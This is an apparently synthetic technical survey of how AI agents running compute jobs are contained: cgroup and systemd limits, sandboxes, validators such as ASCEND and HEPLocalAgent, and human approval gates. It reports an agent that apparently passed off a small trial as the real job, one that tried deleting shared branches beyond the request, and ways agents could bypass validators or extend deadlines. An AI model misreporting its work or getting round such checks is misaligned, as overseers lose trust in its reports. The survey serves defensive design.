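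The kernel can also limit a group's disk speed, through io.max, but the limit misses some writes. Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. The kernel can charge these delayed writes to the right group on only five file systems, including ext4 and XFS. On others, it charges them to the root group, which has no limits.

Another setting, dmem.max, caps the memory a group can use on a device such as a GPU, if the device's driver supports it. In the documentation's example, a group can use up to 1 GiB of a graphics card's memory, which totals about 8 GiB.

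Killing a runaway job one process at a time can fail, because the job may start new processes faster than an administrator can find the old ones. If the administrator writes a 1 to the cgroup.kill file of the job's control group, the kernel kills every process in the group, including any that start during the kill. Writing a 1 to cgroup.freeze instead pauses the group, which gives the administrator time to inspect the job, though the job keeps its memory while paused.

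Control groups cover only the processes that a job starts itself. If the job uses another service, such as the background program that manages containers, to start a process, that process belongs to a different group. An agent with access to such a service could accidentally bypass the limits.

### Disk space and time

io.max limits how fast a job writes but doesn't cap the total. At 200 MB a second, a job can save 1.44 TB in two hours, so io.max alone would not have stopped The AI Scientist's checkpoints. Stopping them would have taken a disk quota, which the file system enforces to limit the space one user or directory can fill. When a job reaches the quota, its next write fails, but other users can still save files.

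Sandbox software might not set a disk quota. OpenSandbox's *resource management*, a guide to a platform for running agents' code, says the platform doesn't directly limit disk space. It suggests capping a container's storage, at 10 GB for example, with an option in Docker, a common program for running containers. The option covers only the container's own files, so a directory shared with the host needs a separate quota.

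On a cluster, the scheduler can enforce a time limit that the agent cannot change. On a single host, systemd can do the same through its RuntimeMaxSec setting. When the time is up, systemd signals the job to stop, waits for a set period so that the job can save its work, and then kills it.

The setting has no effect on services of the type "oneshot", even though that type seems well suited to batch jobs. A service of the type "notify" can send a message requesting more time, so a job of that type could keep extending its own deadline.

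Choosing a time limit is difficult, because a limit that stops a hung job quickly would also stop a long statistical analysis. The psychology-research system in *Closing the empirical loop* applies its coding agent's own timeout or a fixed ceiling, whichever is shorter, so a bad guess by the agent can waste no more time than the ceiling allows. Letting the agent set its own timeout was useful because the data analysis for each study took about eight and a half hours on average, over 72 rounds of acting and checking the result. The system also saves its state regularly to recover from failures.

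The project would still need a total budget, because 72 rounds that each reached a one-hour ceiling would take three days.

### An example configuration

The file below sets limits for one job on a workstation with 16 cores and 64 GB of memory. An administrator owns the file, so an agent working under an ordinary account can't change it. The software that runs the pre-execution check starts the job through systemd with these settings.

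```
[Service]
Type=exec
User=agentjobs
Slice=agents.slice
ExecStart=/opt/launcher/run-job
MemoryHigh=36G
MemoryMax=40G
MemorySwapMax=0
CPUQuota=1200%
TasksMax=500
IOWriteBandwidthMax=/dev/nvme0n1 200M
RuntimeMaxSec=2h
TimeoutStopSec=60
Restart=no
```

The Type line avoids both traps with the time limit, and ExecStart gives the command to run. Each of the other lines prevents a particular kind of trouble:

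| Line | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|
| User | A terabyte of checkpoints, if the administrator also gives this user a 100 GB disk quota |
| Slice | Several jobs that each fit but together exhaust the host |
| MemoryHigh and MemoryMax | A test suite using up the host's memory, so that the kernel kills a database |
| MemorySwapMax | A job overflowing onto the disk and slowing other programs |
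| CPUQuota | A job taking every core, as can happen on a login node |
| TasksMax | The AI Scientist's relaunching script growing past 500 processes and threads |
| IOWriteBandwidthMax | A job saving files so fast that other programs can't use the disk |
| RuntimeMaxSec | Ash's two scripts running without end, or an agent gaining time by editing its script |
| TimeoutStopSec | A job ignoring the signal to stop |
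| Restart | A job starting again after a kill and failing the same way |

The Slice line is necessary because the limits on separate jobs can add up to more memory than the machine has, and two of these jobs could together use 80 GB. It puts all agent jobs in one parent group, and a second file can give that group a MemoryMax of 48 GB. If two jobs reach the shared limit, the kernel may kill the one whose memory use was reasonable, so the launcher still has to check free memory before starting the second.

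Turning off swap also leaves the kernel little to reclaim from a job except cached file data. A job that needs 38 GB would go over MemoryHigh and might run very slowly until its two hours ran out. Monitoring software should look for jobs in this state and raise the limit or stop them.

Nothing in this file would have prevented the DN42 bill. The expensive machines belonged to Amazon, so the agent's own host never ran short of resources.

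### Isolation without limits

Isolation controls what a program can reach, such as files and networks. A program that can't read anyone's files or connect to the internet can still fill the host's memory, although people often assume that sandboxing an agent protects the host's resources too. Containers, gVisor and virtual machines differ in how much they limit resource use by default.

A container's processes are ordinary processes on the host, with no resource limits until someone sets them. With some tools, setting limits is a separate step. For example, *Limiting Container Resources*, part of the manual for the container program Apptainer, describes a flag that applies limits from a separate file.

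gVisor adds a layer between a program and the host by intercepting the program's requests to the kernel and handling them itself. This reduces what hostile code can attack, but it doesn't make the program use less. gVisor's *Resource Model* describes a sandbox that can spread over many cores and a large amount of memory when busy, then give them back. The host can cap the sandbox as a whole. But from outside, the sandbox looks like a single opaque process, so an administrator has to enter it to stop one test suite without also stopping the agent.

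A virtual machine has a fixed size from the start. *Resource management*, a guide for a tool that runs each container as a lightweight virtual machine, gives defaults of four processors and 1 GB of memory. A runaway job can use up that 1 GB but not the host's 64 GB. If the agent runs in the same virtual machine, the job may crash the agent too.

Virtual machines also use more of the host's resources than their stated size. Kata Containers' *host cgroups*, a design document for another tool of this kind, notes that the supporting processes take memory and processor time of their own. The host therefore still needs a control group around the virtual machine and those processes.

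A fixed size doesn't guarantee that every sandbox on a host will fit in memory at once, either. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, can wait to allocate physical memory until a sandbox uses it. As with ordinary Linux programs, this works only if the sandboxes don't all need their memory at the same time.

### What limits cost

Providers have a strong reason to pack sandboxes closely, because unused memory becomes a larger part of the bill as models get cheaper. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Li and colleagues calculated that sandbox processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The model accounted for the rest.

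Reserving memory for each agent's brief peaks limits how many agents fit on a host. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a 128 GB machine has room for only 32 to 64 agents if each reserves its peak of 2 to 4 GB. Those agents would use less than 36% of the processors, and each would be near its peak less than 2% of the time. Capping agents' memory near their average use would fit many more on the machine but would cause frequent kills.

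Killing a job is especially harmful when it also kills the agent. The agent loses its context, and restarting it is slow, since starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of total task time in these measurements. The restarted agent may not get as far as it did before.

A soft limit on the whole container avoids the kill but can slow the agent down, because the kernel doesn't distinguish the agent's own software from the test suite the agent launched and may take memory from both. Keeping the agent and its jobs in separate groups prevents this.

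Processor limits can cause failures that look like the model provider's fault. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a program called a runner to send requests to models and read the replies. According to METR's *Runbook*, a runner with too little processor time can't read the provider's complete reply before its own deadline, so it records a timeout. It then sends the request again, which adds to the load and wastes the tokens in the first reply.

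In one large evaluation, 73,455 of 297,000 model calls timed out, about a quarter, while providers limited the number of requests in only 37 cases. The problem went unnoticed for about ten hours, and this happened three times.

An affected runner typically works for hours without a timeout. Then 50 to 100% of its calls fail, whichever model it is using, until it runs out of memory, restarts and works normally again. Unlike with a fault at the provider, the gateway, which passes requests between the runner and the providers, logs the same calls as successful.

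METR now monitors the processor limit directly, using the kernel's count of how often it pauses a group of processes for using up its processor time. One alarm goes off if these pauses occur in at least 60% of periods for ten minutes, and another counts timeouts. The recommended fixes are to give the runner more processor time or memory, start its sandboxes more gradually, and restart a stuck runner instead of letting it continue for hours.

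An agent that doesn't know about throttling on the host would probably blame the provider and retry, which makes the shortage worse. The error messages it receives should therefore report any throttling, just as a validator's refusal should state the cap.

### Slowing a job instead of killing it

Zheng and colleagues designed a controller, AgentCgroup, that gives each command its own limit, so a git command and a test suite can have different limits. When an agent runs a shell command, a small wrapper creates a temporary control group for it, records the command's peak memory and running time, and removes the group when the command finishes. The agent software needs no changes.

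The agent can attach a hint before each command, such as "memory:high" for a test suite, and the wrapper turns it into a soft limit. The hint is only advice, which is sensible because agents are poor at forecasting their resource use. When memory runs short, code inside the kernel delays requests from low-priority commands, and freezes those commands if the delays aren't enough. If the kernel still has to kill a command, the wrapper adds a note to the error output with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller.

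The controller works inside the kernel because software outside it takes tens of milliseconds to react. Memory use in the recorded sessions rose by as much as 3 GB a second, so a 50-millisecond delay could allow another 150 MB of growth. A host with a gigabyte free can absorb that, but one tightly packed with jobs may not have enough memory left.

The team tested the controller by replaying the memory use of three recorded sessions at 50 times normal speed. One had high priority and two had low priority, and their peaks added up to about 1,233 MB:

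| Memory available | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MB | The kernel killed one low-priority session | All three sessions finished |
| 1,300 MB | 95% of high-priority memory requests took 70.97 ms or less | 95% took 50.14 ms or less |

The second result is a 29% reduction in 95th-percentile latency. This latency is the wait for memory, so the agent didn't necessarily finish its task 29% sooner. In the tighter test, the controller delayed low-priority requests 239 times, and the high-priority session took only 2.8% longer.

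This result is promising, but the rise in survival from 66% to 100% comes from a single session, and the controller needed a modified kernel. Because the test was a replay, it also can't show whether a live agent would give useful hints or respond sensibly to the error messages.

Delaying requests works when jobs need their peak memory at different times, but it can't make room for a single job that needs more memory than the host has. Such a job could stay frozen indefinitely, so it still needs a time limit.

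### Holding a command until there is room

Slowing a job can spoil its results if the job measures speed. Suppose an agent is trying to make a program faster. If one version runs on ten cores and the next gets only six because another agent is using the rest, the agent may discard the second version even if it is better. Li and colleagues use the term "tool-call fidelity" for how closely a command's result and running time match those on a machine that reserves the command's full resources.

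The TideSand system makes commands wait before they start. The agent's software reaches the model through a proxy, which holds back any reply containing a heavy command until the host has room. The agent can't tell this delay from a slow model, and the wait doesn't affect the measurement. Replies that only ask to read or edit files skip the processor check.

TideSand predicts a command's processor use from the highest peak among the sandbox's last three heavy commands. If the prediction is at least half the sandbox's limit, it reserves the whole limit. The command can start if

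*U* + *P* + *r* ≤ 0.7 × *C*

where *C* is the number of cores, *U* is the number in use, *r* is the new reservation, and *P* is the part of recent reservations that measured use does not yet include. On 56 cores, the ceiling is 39.2. Suppose 25 cores are in use, and a command that started a moment ago has reserved eight but is using only one so far. Then *P* is 7, and another eight-core command would bring the total to 40, so it has to wait. Without *P*, the total would be 33 and the command would start too early. This is the same race that lets two designs spend one budget.

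A similar rule covers traffic between the processors and memory. When the host's memory is over 90% full, TideSand also moves data to disk from sandboxes that are waiting for a model, and restores it before their next command.

Some predictions will still be too low, so TideSand saves the full state of a sandbox before certain heavy commands. If the host stays above 85% of its capacity for processing or memory traffic for three seconds, TideSand stops whichever of these commands are furthest over their reservations. It then restores their sandboxes and reruns the commands later. This happened to fewer than 0.5% of commands in the tests. Rerunning a command is safe only if its effects stay inside the sandbox, because a command that had already rented a server might rent a second one.

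The researchers recorded agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three benchmarks, then replayed the runs on a 64-core server. They counted a command as faithful if it took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs with full reservations. Full reservations were accurate but wasteful, and in one workload they left the processors 77% idle over six hours. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as full reservations did, with similar fidelity. Its fidelity was 7 to 44% higher than that of simpler ways of sharing the host at similar speeds.

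Admitting sandboxes by current use alone also changed the agents' scores. The researchers used AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms, and scored the same finished programs under each policy. Across 32 tasks, admitting by current use changed scores by an average of +77%, while TideSand changed them by −4%. A second run with full reservations differed from the first by +1%. The standard deviation for the +77% average was 278%, so a few very large errors probably account for much of that average.

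Holding commands back seems to produce most of the system's effect. When the researchers tested it alone, the results were close to those of the full system, but throughput was lower.

They also tested a version of AgentCgroup, which had fidelity between 52% and 84%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their version couldn't create a group for each command and applied limits to whole sandboxes instead. AgentCgroup is also designed mainly to keep jobs alive and protect the important ones, even if others run slowly.

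TideSand does not yet manage GPUs, which are the scarcest resource in many experiments. It also relies on a fixed cap on each sandbox's processors and memory in case a prediction is badly wrong. A site that combines it with time limits should start timing each command when it begins to run, so that time spent waiting for capacity does not count against the job.

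## How well do validators work when tested?

A runtime limit can stop a job regardless of its design, but a validator is useful only if it rejects the right designs. Testing a validator requires some requests that it should reject and some that it should accept. Two teams published such tests in 2026, with nearly opposite results.

Liu and colleagues tested the validator in ASCEND, their system for letting an agent run jobs on university clusters. The validator accepted no requests that broke the rules, but it refused some legitimate ones. In *HEPLocalAgent 1.0*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested a system that turns plain-English requests into particle-physics simulations. In the main test, the system refused no legitimate requests, but it let through more than half of the problematic ones in altered form.

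### Thirty violations

ASCEND can describe each job in a file with fixed fields, which a program called hpcrun checks before submission. Because this validator is ordinary code, Liu and colleagues could test it without an agent. They wrote 30 requests that each broke a rule and recorded the result of each check, without sending anything to a scheduler.

| Kind of violation | Tested | Rejected | Held for approval |
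|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Commands hidden in the job description | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Extra scheduler instructions slipped into a field | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Files outside the permitted folders | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Budget and approval | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Invalid job description | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Attempts to evade the scan | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Some violations were well hidden. One request put a line break in the job's name so that the text after it would no longer count as part of the name. Another placed a forbidden command after six megabytes of padding. Each rejection cited the rule that the request had broken.

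Only three of the 30 requests concerned budgets. The validator held one of them, as intended, because it asked for 10 node-hours (a node-hour is one machine for one hour) and anything above 8 needs a person's approval.

The test is therefore much better evidence about hidden commands than about oversized jobs. Even if the three budget requests were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%. The developers wrote the requests rather than sampling them at random, so a perfect score shows only that the validator catches the violations they thought of.

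### False denials

The validator rejected three of the 14 legitimate requests, all because it scans for forbidden words and doesn't distinguish between running a command and mentioning it. The rejected requests included a comment in a shell script, a README file, and a docstring (a description stored inside a program), each describing something that users must not do. An agent could get past such a rejection by deleting the warning, which would make the documentation worse without changing the job.

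Three of 14 requests is 21.4%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be from about 8% to 48%. The scan was more precise in other ways. It accepted a program named "sudoku_solver", although the name starts with "sudo", the command for acting as an administrator. It also allowed the file-permission setting 755 but refused 777, which lets every user change a file.

None of the three false denials involved a number. A check on node-hours reads a numeric field, so a sentence in a README can't affect it.

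Other fixed checks have had the same trouble with prose. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised a recipient only in free text, but the check used a fixed list. Another false alarm came from a check that counted identical requests to catch agents stuck in a loop. An agent triggered it by rereading a list of labels while adding new ones. A limit on retries could similarly raise a false alarm when an agent reruns a test suite after each code change.

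Agents can still complete a task after a validator blocks one of their actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that blocks agents' actions in simulated airline and retail customer service. Among trials with a blocked action, agents completed the task in 52 of 68 airline trials and 108 of 131 retail trials. However, the blocked actions were attempted violations, such as acting without the customer's confirmation, and the agent could often fix the problem by asking. If a validator wrongly blocks a valid action, the agent may have nothing to fix.

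### Optional and mandatory gates

ASCEND's validator checks only the requests that go through hpcrun. Liu and colleagues also describe four pieces of scientific work that the agent carried out under an author's supervision:

- It repaired a fault that the team had planted in a two-GPU job.
- It reproduced the published scores of a weather-forecasting model.
- It cut the running time of a simulator for avalanches and similar flows from about twelve hours to about two.
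- It found two bugs in that simulator, one of which had been changing the results.

The agent submitted all four jobs through Slurm's ordinary commands, so the validator checked none of them. The agent had normal shell access under the researcher's account, which also owned the files containing the validator's rules. Only its instructions and the author watching it kept the agent within the site's rules. The paper distinguishes rules that an agent has been told to follow from rules that software enforces.

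A system's documentation can call a check mandatory even when the software doesn't enforce it. *Magnolia* (2026) describes an agent for computational chemistry and says that a check before each job is mandatory. The check confirms that the input files exist and aren't empty, and that the molecular structures are valid. But the agent has to start the check, and the tool that submits jobs doesn't require it.

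An instruction may be enough to get a cooperative agent to validate its jobs. Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*, told an agent that it had to use a validation tool before submitting a job. Over 432 runs, the agent reliably used the tool once per job. But an instruction gives no protection if the agent misreads it or loses it from a long conversation, which is also when the agent is more likely to write a bad design.

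Slurm offers both kinds of gate. A command-line filter runs as part of the user's submission command. According to SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API*, this is a safer place than the controller for slow checks, such as looking up a quota, but a user can turn the filter off by loading a different configuration file. SchedMD therefore advises sites that use the filter for their policies to enforce them in the controller too, through the submission check described earlier. According to SchedMD's slides, *cli filter*, the controller holds locks while that check runs, so a slow check can delay the scheduler for everyone.

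Jackson (2023), in *Too many associations*, asked whether a user could bypass the controller's check by calling Slurm's programming interface directly instead of using its commands. After looking at the code, he concluded that all the routes seemed to go through the check.

ASCEND needs only a laptop and an account on each cluster, but making its budget rule mandatory in this way would require an administrator. This limits what a researcher can do alone, because an agent using the researcher's account can switch off any validator that the researcher can.

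Another approach is to give the model no direct access to the scheduler. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a job script that a person has written for a particular supercomputer. The model can fill in a few values, such as the number of machines, but can't rewrite the script. The paper's example fixes the time limit at two hours in the script but sets no limit of its own on the number of machines, so even when the model has to use such a script, each value it can choose needs a cap.

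Prepared tools limit flexibility. Dawson and colleagues found that each new kind of calculation required another tool, and that the number of tools grew quickly once the scientific question changed. Their full system therefore lets models write new workflow code, but still sends the finished code to the supercomputer through the controlled route.

### Did the validator improve the agent's work?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether ASCEND's fixed format helped an agent write correct submissions. One agent used the format, and a general coding agent with the same model wrote its submissions without it. Both had the site's documentation but received no feedback from the validator. Each agent attempted five tasks twice.

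Both agents got all ten submissions right. A simple script that could not adapt succeeded at one task out of five. The ASCEND agent took more turns, averaging 5.3 against the other agent's 2.9. So the format brought no measurable benefit on this task, and a capable model followed rules that the documentation stated plainly.

That result doesn't make a validator redundant. Ten correct submissions out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 72%, which would mean many bad jobs on a busy cluster. The tasks also didn't test whether a validator stops an agent's incorrect submissions, which is its main purpose.

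In the first version of the results, ASCEND scored 10 out of 10 and the general agent 6 out of 10, but this 40-point gap came from an error in the grading program. ASCEND's format states a file path as plain text, while a shell script often builds the same path from variables, which the grader didn't follow properly. The team corrected five faults in the grader, all of which had penalised shell scripts. The corrections changed four of the general agent's failures to successes and removed ASCEND's advantage.

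Liu and colleagues then gave the corrected grader 11 submissions known to be bad and six known to be good. It rejected all 11 bad submissions and accepted five of the good ones. The sixth, which it wrongly rejected, was another README describing forbidden actions. They say the grader still needs a test on new outputs, because they had corrected it using the same outputs it was scoring.

They had a similar experience with a program that checks the numerical results of a simulation. They planted ten errors in the simulation, and the checker at first caught six. Three of the four misses came from mistakes in how they had planted the errors. The fourth came from a real gap in the checker. The simulation had switched to less precise arithmetic, and the checker had loosened its tolerance to match instead of using the precision the task required. Testing the checker only on correct simulations would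 not have revealed this gap.

### HEPLocalAgent

HEPLocalAgent prepares simulations of particle collisions. A physicist might ask for 10,000 collisions that produce a pair of top quarks, at a total energy of 13 teraelectronvolts (TeV), followed by a simulation of the detector. A language model running on the researcher's own hardware turns the request into fixed fields. Ordinary code then restores any values it can recognise in the original text, checks the design and writes the commands. In this example, it would set each beam to 6.5 TeV. The user sees the commands and approves them before anything runs.

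An energy scan, which repeats a simulation at several energies, can have at most 20 points and a total of 200,000 events, or simulated collisions. Singh and Vempati describe these caps as guardrails against accidental workloads. MadGraph, the program that generates the collisions, can run for at most 1,800 seconds.

The test used 20 ordinary requests and 30 that probed the system's limits. Of those 30, six were valid and 24 should not have produced a runnable design. Four models attempted the 30, and two of those models also attempted the ordinary requests. That gave 96 problematic cases and 62 valid ones, excluding two valid cases with no model response.

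The system stopped 39 of the 96 problematic cases before the approval stage. The other 57 reached that stage after the software had dropped or reinterpreted part of the request or filled in a default. The system refused none of the 62 valid cases, but it changed the requested physics in five of them, all from the same model.

| | ASCEND | HEPLocalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the test | A finished job description | A request in English |
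| Problematic cases stopped | 30 of 30, one held for approval | 39 of 96 |
| Valid cases refused | 3 of 14 | 0 of 62 |
| Cases about budgets or excessive resources | 3, all stopped | 12, of which 2 stopped |

The two systems were tested differently, so the table doesn't show that ASCEND has the better validator. ASCEND's test started from finished job descriptions, so the violation was always there for the validator to find. In HEPLocalAgent, a model interpreted the request first, and the problem could disappear from the design before the checks ran. HEPLocalAgent stopped between 7 and 12 of the 24 problematic requests depending on the model, even though the checks stayed the same.

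The absence of false denials also needs qualification, because the 62 cases came from only 26 different requests. In a separate comparison, the system blocked one of 43 correct designs because its check on the output's name was too strict. A system that rarely refuses anything will have few false denials, so the figure should be read alongside the 57 cases that got through. Singh and Vempati chose those requests to be difficult, and they caution against treating the result as a failure rate for ordinary use.

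### The oversized simulations

Only three of the 30 difficult requests were for excessive resources. Testing them with four models made 12 cases, and the appendix shows that the system stopped two. It did worse only on the contradictory requests, stopping one of 12.

Three of the ten requests that got through exceeded a limit that produces only a warning. One test request asked for 10 million events, 50 times the hard cap for a whole scan. That cap applies only to scans, so the software issued a warning and continued. Singh and Vempati therefore call the case borderline, but they kept their original expectation that the system should have stopped it.

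A warning helps little when nobody is there to read it. In another test, a simulation of 100,000 events used its full 1,800 seconds. At that rate, 10 million events would take about 50 hours, so the time limit would end the run with roughly 1% of the work done. The host would be safe, but half an hour would be wasted. Multiplying the time per event by the number of events before launch could prevent that.

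Many of the other oversized requests probably got through because the software didn't recognise them as scans. Across all the problematic cases, it reduced 15 scans to a single run each. Suppose a user asks for a scan from 1 to 5 TeV in steps of 0.1 TeV, which has 41 points, about twice the cap. If the software recognises the scan, it works out the points with ordinary code and rejects the request. If the model treats the request as a single simulation, the design contains only one energy, so the cap never applies.

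The misread scan harms the research, because the user asked how a result changes with energy and would get its value at only one energy. It does not endanger the host, since one run is far less work than 41. A validator with access to the original request might catch the mistake, because a design with a single energy is wrong for a request that mentions a range and a step, whatever the size of the job.

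HEPLocalAgent also recorded one successful job as a timeout. The simulation of 100,000 events had produced every file the user requested, but it reached the 1,800-second limit during its final bookkeeping. HEPLocalAgent doesn't retry failed runs by itself, but an agent that did would spend another half hour repeating finished work and would probably hit the limit at the same point. Software that enforces a time limit should record separately whether the job ran out of time and whether its outputs are complete.

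### When the software changes the request

The appendix gives the main reason why each of the 57 problematic cases got through:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The software dropped the unacceptable part and kept the rest | 16 |
| A scan became a single run | 15 |
| Nothing detected a contradiction | 11 |
| Defaults filled the gaps in an ambiguous request | 8 |
| The software reinterpreted a garbled particle name | 4 |
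| The request exceeded a limit that only gives a warning | 3 |

Whether all 57 count as failures depends on what the validator is for. If a user asks for a simulation and also asks the system to run their own code, dropping the code and keeping the simulation protects the computer. None of the unsafe code in the tests ended up in a finished design. Singh and Vempati still count these cases as failures because the design leaves out part of what the user asked for.

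In 17 cases the software changed something the user had stated explicitly about the science. These cases are the most troubling because users can see when a request is refused, but they may not notice that a simulation answers a different question if it runs normally and produces plausible results. A validator that shrinks a job to fit a cap without telling the user does the same kind of harm.

Some silent changes improved the designs. In a separate comparison, Singh and Vempati scored the designs in 47 responses from three models before and after the software corrected and checked them. The number of correct designs rose from 11 to 43. The software made corrections in 36 cases, for example by restoring an energy or a number of events that the user had stated and the model had got wrong. Those corrections brought the design closer to the request, whereas reducing a scan to one run took it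 further away.

These counts also depend on the scoring. The scoring program relied on certain conventions, such as a fixed name for the output folder, that HEPLocalAgent didn't follow. Without an adjustment for this, the number of correct designs rose only from 7 to 19. Much of the apparent difference was due to format, as with ASCEND's first grader, but here the improvement remained with or without the adjustment.

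Differences between the models may explain why fixed code helped so much in this test but made no difference in ASCEND's. HEPLocalAgent uses models small enough to run on a researcher's own machine, and they often got details wrong. ASCEND's agent ran on Claude Code and had read the site's rules. The tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

HEPLocalAgent already records whether an important value came from the user, the model or a default. It could use that record to list every change next to the finished design, and refuse to continue if it had dropped something the user stated. Singh and Vempati plan to make the system ask the user about unclear requests. For now, they advise against running it unattended. They used automatic approval in their comparisons, so they did not measure how many of the altered designs a physicist would have caught.

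### What the checks leave out

A design can pass every check and still fail for a reason the checks don't cover. Singh and Vempati ran seven of the approved simulations, and two failed because the requested collision, meant to produce a Higgs boson and a jet of particles, was impossible in the chosen simplified physics model. The reference solution from the team's own benchmark failed in the same way.

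Sochat and Milroy's tests show the same problem with resource requests. Their agent had to turn a request in English into a job on five machines with 320 parallel tasks. It succeeded in 423 of 432 runs. The agent used its validation tool reliably, but the tool checked the size of the simulated problem and not the number of machines or the form of the program's options. By one account in the paper, six of the nine failures were jobs that requested too few resources, such as 64 tasks on a single machine, and then ran out of time. The agent seems to have launched a small trial after a first attempt failed, and then reported the trial as the real job.

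The paper also gives a different account of the nine failures, in which seven came from the cluster software and only two from the agent. Both accounts include badly formed options, which the validator did not cover, but only one gives a reason to check for a minimum on resources as well as a maximum.

Validation can cover more if the simulation program checks its own input. Dawson and colleagues use a dry run, in which the program reads its input and reports on the calculation without carrying it out. This can reveal missing files, inconsistent physics and the resources the job will need. The resource figure is especially useful because it comes from the program that will run the job and replaces the agent's guess. But a dry run is possible only if the program's developers have built one in, and a script that an agent has just written is unlikely to have one.

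## When should a person decide?

A validator can calculate that a sweep needs 240 GPU-hours, but not whether the result would be worth it. For such cases it needs a third option besides accepting or refusing the request, which is to hold it until a person with the right authority approves it. ASCEND's validator did this with the request for 10 node-hours.

### Which requests to hold

Holding a request only makes sense if a person could reasonably approve it. If a job is too big for the host, approval won't make it fit, so the validator should refuse it. A cap of 100 GPU-hours per design is different, because someone chose that number and can make an exception. A site could accept designs up to 100 GPU-hours, hold those between 100 and 500, and refuse anything larger. A researcher with a good reason for a 240-GPU-hour sweep could then get it approved, and the agent wouldn't have to cut seeds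 to fit under the cap.

A request to raise a limit should also go to a person, preferably the one responsible for what the limit protects. The head of a project can decide how to use its GPU-hours, but only an administrator should let one job use more of a shared host.

Some actions need a person's approval whatever their size, because nobody can undo them. Deleting a dataset takes almost no computing, so no resource cap will catch it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

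A held request needs a deadline. If nobody answers in time, the software should treat that as a refusal and tell the agent, which can then work on something else. If the approval comes late, the pre-execution check still has to run.

### One approval for a whole campaign

It is harder to settle how often to ask a person. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) asked for a person's decision once to cover a whole series of measurements. Their agent worked in a self-driving laboratory in Toronto, where software helps choose experiments and operates the instruments. People had prepared a plate with 24 versions of a dye-making reaction and four controls, each in its own well. The agent chose which wells to measure and in what order, interpreted the results, and looked for the version that made the most dye.

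Before the agent can start a campaign, the researcher sees an approval card with the permitted wells, the objective, the instrument method and the maximum number of injections (an injection is one measurement of one sample). The researcher approves or denies the whole plan. After approval, code checks that each submission names a permitted well that isn't already queued, uses the approved method and stays within the injection limit. A separate switch controls whether the agent may submit single injections outside a campaign.

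In the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes. Three were identical calls repeated in a row, and in three others the agent requested a well already in the queue. The agent adjusted after each refusal. It never tried to exceed the injection limit or use an unapproved method, so the campaign didn't test those two checks.

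The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. The agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results in that time. If each submission had needed its own approval, the instrument would have stood idle until someone answered.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface didn't allow changes to an approved plan, so the new limit went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The researcher wanted this change, but any program that could write to the record could have raised the limit the same way. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

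A generous limit may also change how the agent works. The Toronto team replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with limits from 1 to 28 injections:

| Injection limit | Campaigns that identified the best well |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. A random order would take 14.5 on average, which is an easy standard to beat. With a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent went through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st injection. That was a single campaign, but it suggests that whoever raises a limit should ask what the extra measurements are for.

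### An approval for every submission

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that asks for a person's approval more often. Researchers and coding agents use it to build scientific workflows, which are sets of linked jobs, and run them on shared computers. By default, an agent can read records and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before submitting any workflow and before writing outside those folders, since it could otherwise change its own permission settings. Users can turn off confirmation for routine shell commands, but not for submissions.

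| | Toronto laboratory | PegasusAI Studio |
|---|---|---|
| What a person approves | The whole campaign, once | Each workflow submission |
| Work covered by one approval | Up to 20 injections, later 30 | 14 to 350 jobs in the case studies |
| What the agent can do without asking | Submit any measurement within the approved limits | Read records and edit project files |
| What happens if the plan changes | No approval route for amendments | The next submission needs approval |

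In one case study, an agent rebuilt the software behind the first image of a black hole. Two runs failed because three of the four container images were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the missing images and resubmitted the workflow. The third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, and the user typed only two prompts. If the user had been asleep, the repaired workflow would have waited for approval until morning.

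A person asked to approve either of the failed runs probably wouldn't have noticed the missing images, but code can check for a file almost instantly. Studio already has a similar check that stops a workflow if it expects a shared disk and the target machines don't have one. Checks like these should run before the approval request, so that nobody spends time reviewing a design that can't run.

Studio relies on each coding agent's built-in permission system for approval, so a job submitted directly to the scheduler might bypass approval, just as it might bypass ASCEND's validator. In Toronto, the software that passes requests to the instrument enforces the approved limits.

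Thareja and colleagues don't report how many submissions users approved or refused. Most users so far have been the developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. The case studies show that an agent can work under this arrangement, but not that the approvals prevented any mistakes.

Campaign approval suits a long series of small, similar steps, because code can cap the total in advance. Approving each submission makes more sense when every workflow is different. A site could also combine the two by approving a workflow with a total budget and, say, three attempts, so the agent could repair and resubmit it within those limits without asking again. Studio's developers say agents might eventually resubmit repaired workflows unattended, but they first want evidence that agents do this reliably. They have built a way to record what happens after each failed run, but had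 no user feedback to evaluate at the time of writing.

### Approval by habit

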